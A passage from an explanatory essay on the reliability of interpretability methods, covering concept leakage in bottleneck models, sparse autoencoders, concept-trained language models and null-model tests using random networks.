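A concept unit usually gives a score rather than a yes or no. In sequential and joint training, the classifier learns from these scores, and their exact values can carry information that the concept doesn't. Researchers call this leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates it with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Those two concepts don't distinguish the animals, but an encoder that recognises the animal might score fur slightly above tail for a cat and tail slightly above fur for a dog.

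Suppose the scores are 0.62 and 0.58. The classifier multiplies their difference by 100 and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function:

| | Fur | Tail | 100 × (fur − tail) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.62 | 0.58 | 4 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.58 | 0.62 | −4 | 2% |
| Cat, fur set to 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 42 | over 99.9% |
| Dog, fur set to 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 38 | over 99.9% |
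| Either, both set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Every score is above 0.5, so both concepts count as correctly predicted for both animals. But the classifier uses only the difference between the scores. If a user correctly tells the model that the dog has fur, the model classifies the dog as a cat with complete confidence.

Joint training strongly rewards this code. With both scores at 0.60, the concept loss (cross-entropy) is 1.0217. The code raises it to 1.0228 but lowers the loss on the animal from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.018. The code therefore gives a lower total loss than the equal scores for any λ below about 600. It works just as well with more confident scores, such as 0.99 and 0.98, if the classifier multiplies by 400. In sequential training, the encoder isn't trained on the animal labels, but if its scores happen to differ between cats and dogs, the classifier can still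 learn to use the difference.

### When correct concepts make the answer worse

Bottlenecks are attractive partly because a person can correct a mistaken concept, which often improves the answer. On the x-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error.

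Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird experiment and counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once. In their "soft" models, the classifier reads scores. In the "hard" ones it sees only 0s and 1s, and it learns from the true labels:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
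| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% makes the concept predictions look worse than they are. The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained with the same λ got 96.9% of individual concepts right, and if its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right for only about 3% of birds. But their independent model had a similar average concept accuracy, and the corresponding model in the table got every concept right for almost half the birds. The joint model seems to spread its concept errors across birds whose species it identifies correctly.

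The true concepts are enough to identify the species in this dataset. As Havasi and colleagues supplied more of them, the independent and hard models improved, but the sequential and joint soft models quickly became less accurate and still made mistakes when they had all the concepts.

Such a drop can also happen without leakage. A classifier trained on scores like 0.62 may respond badly to a 1 because it has never seen one. Koh and colleagues suspected this was part of the problem in their bird models, where an intervention sets a raw score to an extreme value chosen somewhat arbitrarily. When they fed the classifier probabilities instead, interventions worked better, though the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A failed intervention shows that the unit doesn't work as named, but finding out why takes further tests.

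Havasi and colleagues' main remedy is the autoregressive model in the last row of the table. It predicts each concept using the ones it has already predicted, so it can learn, for example, that fur and scales rarely occur together. Its species accuracy came within half a point of the leaky joint model's. Because the classifier is trained on true labels, it cannot learn a code in the scores. However, this method would not detect whether the encoder was identifying black wings from a crow's beak.

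### Measuring what leaks

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure leakage by comparing how much a score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage for concept j is

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉⱼ is the predicted score, cⱼ is the true label, I is mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another) and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with. In the example with cats and dogs, the true fur label reveals nothing about the animal and the fur score reveals everything, so the leakage is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

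Accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on computer-generated images of shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model's task accuracy with that of a classifier trained on true concepts. The λ = 0.1 model matched the classifier, while the λ = 0.01 model fell 67.4 percentage points short. The leakage measures distinguished the two models.

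Concepts-task leakage correlated with this loss at 0.54 to 0.84 across six datasets, more strongly than an older measure did on every one. Interconcept leakage correlated more strongly than the older measure on only three. Increasing λ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a linear classifier for a task that wasn't linear in the concepts increased it in seven of nine.

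These measures compare the amount of information, not its content. If fur and tail were equally informative about the animal and the labels of their two units were swapped, both measures would be zero. Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, but it might not reveal a unit that had lost a little information about its own concept and gained an equal amount about something else.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for specific information in the units beyond their named concepts. They point out that the training loss requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from holding other information, and in the worst case a unit could encode the entire image. In one test, the task was to name the shape of an object in a room, and the concepts did not include floor colour, wall colour or orientation. Even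 after accounting for the true concepts, the units reduced uncertainty about the floor and wall colours by 18.1%, and about the orientation, which had nothing to do with the task, by 20.6%.

That model predicted both the concepts and the shape with 100% accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. At the strongest setting, the measured leakage was zero and the model still predicted every concept correctly, but its accuracy on shape fell to 30.1%. Most of the original model's accuracy on shape therefore depended on something other than the named concepts.

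With the weakest penalty, measured leakage about the floor and walls fell to 2.5%, but accuracy on shape stayed at 100%, probably because the units carried the shape itself, which the leakage measure doesn't cover. Penalties had a much smaller effect on photographs of birds, where the strongest one reduced task accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

### Random strings as concepts

Many recent bottleneck models don't need people to label the concepts. A language model suggests the names, and a vision-language model, which compares images with text, scores how well each name fits each image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of model using random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", as concept names, and then using terms from Roman law. The model was still more than 85% accurate on images from 100 everyday classes.

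This happens because both stages are linear. If h is the activation from the image network, the encoder multiplies it by a matrix W_c and the classifier multiplies the result by W_f:

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

The whole model is a linear probe on h. Suppose h has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the classes differ only in h₁. If the score for one nonsense concept is h₁ + h₂ and the score for another is h₁ − h₂, the classifier can recover h₁ exactly by averaging them. The concepts' names don't affect the classification as long as there are enough distinct concepts to preserve the information that separates the classes.

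Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the encoder so that the two matrices can't merge, and they argue that this makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. The step removes the algebraic shortcut, but it can't guarantee that the bottleneck won't leak, because the bird models of Koh and Havasi leaked despite having deep nonlinear encoders. Tapli and colleagues also want researchers to routinely compare relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, which is useful for any architecture. If a model is as accurate with concepts from Roman law as with a list of visual features, its accuracy is no evidence that the bottleneck holds the concepts it is named after.

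### Side channels

A list of concepts is rarely complete enough for a difficult task, so some models add a side channel, a set of unnamed values z that the classifier also receives. The prediction becomes f(ĉ, z), and the classifier might ignore the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean interventions on a single concept, because it might carry information about that concept too.

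Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a simple check. They run the model normally, and again with z replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, for example by averaging over the values of z from the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer. (For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence, but their own formula gives about 4.3.)

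Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits themselves and contain everything the task requires. But a low score doesn't always mean that the side channel holds outside information. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear classifier can't compute this from the two concepts, but the side channel can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and the classifier only has to add them. The side channel then contains only information from the named concepts, yet the model fails without it.

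Debot and Marra also use disagreement between the two runs as a penalty in training. In one model that judged whether faces looked young, the penalty moved much of the classifier's weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. (Making the side channel statistically independent of the concepts is another proposal, but the classifier could still rely on it.)

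The score doesn't test whether the named units hold the concepts they are named after. The model that distinguishes cats from dogs by a code in the fur and tail scores would get 100%, because it has no side channel.

### Supervised states that the model barely uses

Without a strict bottleneck, supervising an internal state may have little effect on how the model uses it. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) tested this in a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that produces a few extra vectors between viewing an image and answering a question. Training pulls these vectors towards a representation of the relevant part of the image, and researchers often judge the result by cosine similarity to that target.

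Zhang and colleagues trained five variants and tested them on 191 questions about details in cluttered images. Variants whose vectors were closer to their targets tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. But this correlation depends on two variants that build up the vectors in stages, which had cosine similarities of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 57.1%. Among the other three, accuracy rose slightly with cosine similarity, from 69.6% at 0.464 to 71.7% at 0.556.

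Zhang and colleagues' corruption test is better evidence. They set the supervised vectors to zero, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from a different question. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions, so the model barely used the information in the vectors. Accuracy still differed by up to 14.6 points between the variants, which they attribute to training changing weights that the rest of the model shares.

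Linear probes trained to predict the answer's letter from the last of these vectors were 32.5–41.9% accurate, while always choosing the most common letter would give 37%. This fits the finding that the vectors contribute little to the answer. It doesn't show that the visual information was missing, because a good representation of part of an image need not reveal whether the answer is A or B.

A strict concept bottleneck rules out this kind of bypass because the answer must pass through the named units. Language models trained on concept labels often have other paths to the output, so they need a similar corruption test.

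### When an installed concept deserves its name

A unit trained to represent wing colour can represent it as well as one that came to do so without that training. The reasonable test is whether interventions on the unit have the effects its name implies. Changing it from "brown" to "black" should affect the answer as black wings should, and setting it to the correct value should help more often than it hurts. The fur unit in the example fails this test because setting it to the correct value changes the model's answer from dog to cat.

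*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is desirable. If the concepts are incomplete, a model that uses nothing else can't be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies what the concepts lack and leaves the information about each concept in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the task error when every concept unit is set to its true value.

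The main example is a leaky model that uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, plus 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck with no unnamed units. Their concept units had almost the same AUC, 0.937 and 0.939, and interventions worked better in the leaky model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted units, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks that differed only in random seed. A leaky model trained without the extra training term shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

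This is good evidence that a side channel can coexist with concepts that work. But five large weights are little guide to the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the accuracy gap means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the birds. The named concepts explain only part of the leaky model's predictions, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as a consequence of an incomplete concept list. This case is also easier to defend than one in which the wing-colour unit itself encodes extra information, because here that information is kept in separate units.

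Another experiment shows that interventions during training can teach neurons a concept without any concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and set them to the true concept values while the network was learning to identify species. Interventions on these neurons worked after training, and the neurons' own activations predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. The later layers had learned to use the concept values, but the neurons were still much worse at recognising the concepts in a photograph than the units in a normal bottleneck.

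Interventions of this kind test only how a unit affects the answer. A "black wings" unit that detects crows by their beaks could pass every such test and still activate for a white-winged crow. To catch that mistake, researchers need photographs of birds whose wing colour is unusual for their species, labelled with the colour visible in each photograph.

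## Do dictionaries of features avoid the problem?

A probe or steering vector picks out one direction and leaves the rest of the activation unexplained, whereas a dictionary has to account for the whole activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors. This is a stricter requirement, because the features for honesty, obedience and everything else must add up to something the later layers can use.

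### Computing a dictionary from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They described each prompt, such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave the keys to", by three attributes: the name that belongs at the end (IO, here Ana), the repeated name (S, here Ben), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated the activation a at one location, such as the output of an attention head, as

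a ≈ mean(a) + u(IO = Ana) + u(S = Ben) + u(Pos = IO first)

Each feature vector is a difference of means:

u(IO = Ana) = mean(a over prompts with IO = Ana) − mean(a over all prompts)

If an attribute isn't linearly readable from the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grow. Enough data therefore protects this method from the crudest fitted artifacts, such as a feature for an attribute assigned to each prompt by coin toss. But a feature can still get the wrong name. The label "IO begins with A" would get a nonzero vector simply because Ana is in that group.

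Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary on groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying out steps in the task. For two of the tests, they measured the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. This difference averages about 3.3 in normal runs.

- Sufficiency: replace each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction â, and divide the new average by the normal one. A score of 1 means the model does the task as well as before.
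- Necessity: replace each activation with mean(a) + (a − â), which keeps only what the dictionary missed. The score is 1 if this does as much damage as replacing the activation with its mean.
- Control: change Ana to Eve by adding u(IO = Eve) − u(IO = Ana). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when it receives the real activation from a prompt with Eve in Ana's place.

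The supervised dictionary did well on all three. Sufficiency alone would be easy to achieve, because a dictionary with a separate label for every prompt would reconstruct every activation perfectly without separating anything. But the dictionary in this study covers roughly 100,000 combinations of the three attributes with a few hundred vectors. The researchers chose how to group the prompts, but that choice can't make the effects of the names and their order additive, so the fact that they are approximately additive is a finding about GPT-2.

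### Does better control mean better discovery?

Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. The original type, trained on prompts from the task, did well on sufficiency and necessity but was much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Newer types were competitive, even when each edit could change only two features. Freezing the feature vectors at their random starting values made control much worse, so training had found something useful.

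The control test favours the supervised dictionary because it has a feature for exactly the change each edit requires. Suppose GPT-2 instead stored "the first name is Ana" and "the second name is Ana" as separate variables, and a sparse autoencoder found both. If the order of the names is random, the first-name feature is active on half the prompts where IO is Ana, and IO is Ana on half the prompts where that feature is active. Its recall and precision for "IO = Ana" are both 0.5, so its F1 score, which combines them, is also 0.5. The supervised feature's F1 score is 1 by definition, although in this example the sparse autoencoder describes the network better.

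Makelov and colleagues allowed for this with a second version of the test, in which an algorithm chose the best features for each edit regardless of what they stood for. The sparse autoencoder in the example would pass by swapping "the first name is Ana" for "the first name is Eve". But the algorithm uses the target activation to choose features, so a dictionary can pass even if no feature keeps the same meaning from one edit to the next. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because a feature for a whole prompt could pass by overwriting the whole activation.

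Better control therefore shows that the labelled attributes work well for steering the network on this task, but not that they are the variables the network itself uses. Makelov and colleagues say a central limitation of their work is that they "impose the set of attributes". They took the three attributes from earlier causal experiments on GPT-2, which provide much of the evidence that these are the right attributes. A researcher looking for a network's representation of honesty would have no comparable earlier work to rely on.

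### Adding named features to an unsupervised dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can also miss concepts that a user cares about. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (a 2026 conference paper), respond by deleting some of the learned features and adding named ones. They started with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 units, trained on activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and gave each unit two scores:

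- Interpretability: an automatic tool picks the name from a list that best matches the unit's activity across images, using another CLIP model to compare images with names. The score is the strength of the match.
- Steerability: the researchers set the unit to a high value while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, looks at a blank white image and describes it in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the unit's name.

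Of the units, 38.7% scored above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability. If the two were unrelated, about 17.0% would be above average on both, and the actual share was 18.8%. How well a name matches a unit is therefore a very weak predictor of whether the unit will steer the model towards that name.

Kulkarni and colleagues kept only the 30,000 units with the highest combined scores. They then added a unit for each concept on a user's list that the tool had not assigned to any retained unit. Another CLIP model supplied the training labels by scoring how well each image fits each concept's name. Each new unit has a linear encoder, trained to predict those scores from the activation, and a vector that the unit adds to the reconstruction. It is essentially a linear probe paired with a steering vector. Training also restored some of the reconstruction quality lost by deleting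 units and left the original network unchanged.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, other units at zero | Steerability, other units as for the white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded units | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained units | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added named units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Finished dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

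Discarding low-scoring units accounts for 0.084 of the 0.090 gain in interpretability, and the retained units alone are slightly more steerable than the finished dictionary. The added units have the best interpretability score, but they were trained on labels from one CLIP model and scored by a larger one, so their score partly measures how well they learned those labels.

It's also unclear what it means for a concept to be missing. The tool gives each unit only one name, so a concept can be counted as missing because another name matched the unit slightly better. Coverage also depends on the list of concepts used. The original autoencoder covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28.0% of a list of 20,000 common English words. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be readable from CLIP's activations, and adding a unit for it doesn't show that CLIP had a variable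 for it.

### Training a language model on 33,000 named concepts

Labels can also shape the language model itself during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They used a language model to tag millions of passages, grouped similar tags, and had the language model name each group. After adding some labels for things like tone, they had 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with them.

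Just before its output layer, Steerling splits the activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The known part k is a weighted sum of one vector for each named concept. The unknown part u is a similar sum over about three times as many concepts without names, and r is whatever remains. Three losses, added to the usual loss for predicting text, shape these parts:

- The concept loss compares each passage's labels with the model's predictions. If the model gives concept c probability p(c, t) at token t, the probability that c appears somewhere in the passage is 1 − Π(1 − p(c, t)), where the product runs over the tokens being predicted.
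- The reconstruction loss pulls u towards h − k*, where k* is the known part that the correct labels would give. The unknown concepts therefore learn what the named ones leave out.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u, to stop the two parts from duplicating each other.

Since the output layer is linear, each possible word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. The sum is exact because the remainder r is defined as h − k − u, so it would be exact even if every concept vector were random.

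Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the split uninformative. They therefore measure the concepts' share of each score:

share = (|k · w| + |u · w|) / (|k · w| + |u · w| + |r · w|)

Here w holds the output layer's weights for the word. The average share for Steerling was 0.876, but this figure counts unknown concepts along with named ones and ignores cancellation. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −5 and the remainder +1, the share is 91%, even though the word's final score equals the remainder.

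None of the losses rules out leakage, such as a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage during pretraining by replacing the model's own predictions with the correct labels at least half the time.

### Do the machine-written names fit?

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label, as measured by the ratio P(word | concept) / P(word).

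Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the names, and wrote their own names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 and the human-written names 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

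This is good evidence that many of the names describe real patterns in the text. But the word lists come from labelled passages, so the study doesn't test what Steerling's activations represent. Madsen and colleagues tested that separately. For each concept's vector, they found the words whose scores it raises most, and a language model rated how well those words matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The training losses don't directly require this match, so it is some evidence that the vectors mean what their names suggest. Repeating the check with shuffled names would show how high unrelated names score.

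The same check, the concept loss, the independence loss and the concepts' share of the scores all improved as models got larger and trained on more text. Madsen and colleagues conclude that representations become more aligned with human concepts with scale. However, training minimises two of these four measures, and the reconstruction loss helps improve a third. Their improvement shows that larger models learn the supplied concepts better, but not that they would arrive at those concepts by themselves.

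Steering also worked less well than the design might suggest. Madsen and colleagues took a checkpoint from late in pretraining and added concept vectors to its activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the target concept's presence in the text averaged 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they asked for the concept in the prompt. But text quality fell to 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They attribute these problems to the model never encountering such interventions in pretraining, and they added the interventions to a later stage of training. It may also matter that Steerling uses separate weights to detect a concept and to write its vector, since adding the vector doesn't necessarily trigger the detector.

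### Does removing the labels remove the imposition?

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels, but its designer still chooses the form its features take. The standard training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total weight of the active features. Suppose an image network has two variables, "red" and "square", so that its activations are (1, 0) for a red circle, (0, 1) for a blue square and (1, 1) for a red square. A dictionary with the two features (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs all three activations exactly, using a total weight of 2 for the red square. Adding a third feature, (1, 1)/√2, reduces that weight to about 1.41 and keeps the reconstruction exact. The penalty therefore favours a "red square" feature, although the network has no separate variable for red squares.

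Someone must also name the features afterwards, and a feature that is active on replies that are both honest and obedient could be named "honesty" or "obedience".

Automatic naming can work even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network: Pythia before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and a version that kept only the trained weights for converting between words and vectors. Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, with 32 active at a time.

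Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each one from examples. They then gave Llama the explanation and text with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the AUC fell to nearly 0.5.

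The control helps explain the result because it gives a word a different vector each time, whereas a random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector. A feature in a random network can therefore respond reliably to a single word, and "the word *cat*" is a correct explanation of such a feature. Dictionary size may matter too. The largest model's dictionary has about 262,000 features, more than enough for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The smallest model's dictionary has about 33,000, and at that size the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained one.

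Heap and colleagues conclude that high average explanation scores are not enough to show that a method has recovered learned features. They still say that some features from trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that an autoencoder on a random network may be correctly describing the simple things that network does. They also found a difference that the explanation scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few. They treat this range as only a rough sign of how abstract a feature is.

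### The same geometry with or without labels

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders have the same geometry. Both learn a set of directions d₁, …, dₙ and give them weights that can't be negative. Everything they can represent therefore lies in a concept cone:

cone = {α₁d₁ + … + αₙdₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0}

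On this view, supervised and unsupervised methods differ only in how they select the cone. A bottleneck selects directions that predict human labels, while a sparse autoencoder selects directions that reconstruct activations with few active features. Small changes to the autoencoder's settings can produce very different directions with similar reconstruction error, so the data alone don't determine which directions it selects.

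Rocchi and colleagues propose using a bottleneck's concepts as a partial reference for judging sparse autoencoders. One of their measures, coverage, is roughly the share of the bottleneck's directions that the autoencoder's cone can reproduce. Another, R², is the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear regression can predict from the autoencoder's units. They compared trained autoencoders with untrained, randomly initialised ones on three image networks:

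| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.248 | 0.650 | 0.957 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.172 | 0.868 | 0.709 | 0.318 |
| ViT, birds | 0.195 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.763 | 0.204 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.139 | 0.737 | 0.860 | 0.771 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.868 | 0.767 | 0.267 |

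Random directions have much better coverage because they are spread around the whole space. In a plane, for example, the cone of three directions 120 degrees apart covers the whole plane, so they can reproduce any concept. In d dimensions, the cone of 2d random directions covers the whole space half of the time, and these autoencoders had 2d directions.

R² is higher for the trained autoencoders than for random units, especially on the varied photographs in ImageNet, but on birds the random units still predict 71–85% of the variation in the concept scores. A regression on many random units is itself a kind of probe, and it can recover a concept that no single unit represents. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading several measures together, and caution that agreement with a bottleneck means agreement with only one set of human concepts.

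The view that only the selection differs also depends on the network staying fixed. This is true of Kulkarni and colleagues' added units, which are new directions for reading and steering CLIP without retraining it, but the view fits Steerling less well because the labels there also trained the layers that produce the activations.

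## Would the same result appear in a network with nothing to find?

For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks called voxels. The researchers tested each voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. They found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

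At that threshold, 130,000 tests on pure noise would give about 130 false positives. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. In the five journals they checked for 2008, between a quarter and two-fifths of the relevant studies didn't report this correction.

The salmon worked as a null model, because it couldn't have had the structure that the analysis was looking for.

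### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

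Some of the correlations could be luck, as with the voxels, because a researcher who checks many components will find a few that correlate with anything. The probe's success probably has another explanation. The salmon's scan contained only noise, but a random BERT still receives the words. Suppose it does nothing except give each word i a fixed random vector rᵢ. For a sentence of n words, a probe with weights a computes

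a · h = (a · r₁ + a · r₂ + … + a · rₙ) / n

The probe's output is the average of one score per word. Training the probe can give "dreadful" a low score and "superb" a high one, and these scores will also work on new sentences containing the same words. The information about sentiment comes from training the probe, since the network only keeps the words distinct.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

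- Estimation error: the data are too few or too noisy, so the method misses the best explanation. The salmon's active voxels belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation the method can return fits badly. An example is searching for a single honesty direction in a network that stores several kinds of honesty separately.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the evidence cannot choose between them.
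- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the number is correct but answers a different question, as when a researcher cites a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses honesty.

More data reduces estimation error, but it doesn't resolve non-identifiability. In the paper's example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, then answers 1 if either unit is 1. The network still answers correctly with either unit switched off. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B therefore both pass, and preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because they are equally small. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network answers 1, which the explanation that mentions only B cannot predict. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that mentions only A.

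The paper attributes all these failures to non-identifiability. For the random BERT, mismatch seems a better explanation. The activations do predict sentiment, and the mistake would be to claim that BERT had learned to represent it.

### A test against null models

The paper's remedy is to build a salmon for each study:

1. Choose a statistic T that is larger when the explanation fits better, such as accuracy on held-out sentences.
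2. Run the method on the real network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Build B null models and run the whole method again on each, to get T₁, …, T_B.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null results at least as large as T_obs) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real result as part of its own comparison group. If the real network were another draw from the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 null models, it would rank in the top 5 of 100 only 5% of the time, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive rate of at most 5%. This limit holds for any B, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 19 null models to reach 0.05.

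Suppose the honesty researcher fits a probe at each of 32 layers, and the best one is 74% accurate. The researcher then creates 99 networks with random weights, fits 32 probes to each, and records each network's best accuracy. If three of the random networks reach 74% or more, p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If none do, p = 0.01.

The null models need to go through the whole method. Comparing the best of 32 real layers with a single layer of each random network would make the real network look better than it is. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) avoids this mistake. Its statistic is the largest difference in average activation between two groups of examples, taken over all of an autoencoder's features. With the real labels, this was 31.55. Recomputed over all features after each of 200 random relabellings, it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about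 0.005.

The null models also need their own tuning. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used linear probes on the activations of DINOv3, an image network, to predict where people and animals stood in computer-drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for one with random weights. But they had used the same penalty on the probe's weights for both networks, which is harsher on the random one because its activations vary less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's R² rose to 0.66.

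The test doesn't correct for the number of concepts tried. A researcher who tests 20 concepts when there is nothing to find should expect one to pass at 0.05. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, which requires at least 399 null models to reach.

### What happened to the probing results

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. The film-review task this time used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with fully random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers, so the result is weak evidence that BERT does not represent sentiment. It is better evidence that this probe, applied to averaged activations, mostly measures which words are in the sentence.

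For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it can already be read from the word vectors and remains readable after they pass through random layers. On the same kind of task, however, Li and colleagues' logistic regression did far worse with a random GPT-2 than with the trained one.

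The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' results. That ratio is large partly because the random networks differ so little from one another, so the gain in R² is a better guide to how much geography the blocks add.

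### Choosing the null model

*Dead Salmons* lists several kinds of null model and asks researchers to report which they used, because each answers a different question.

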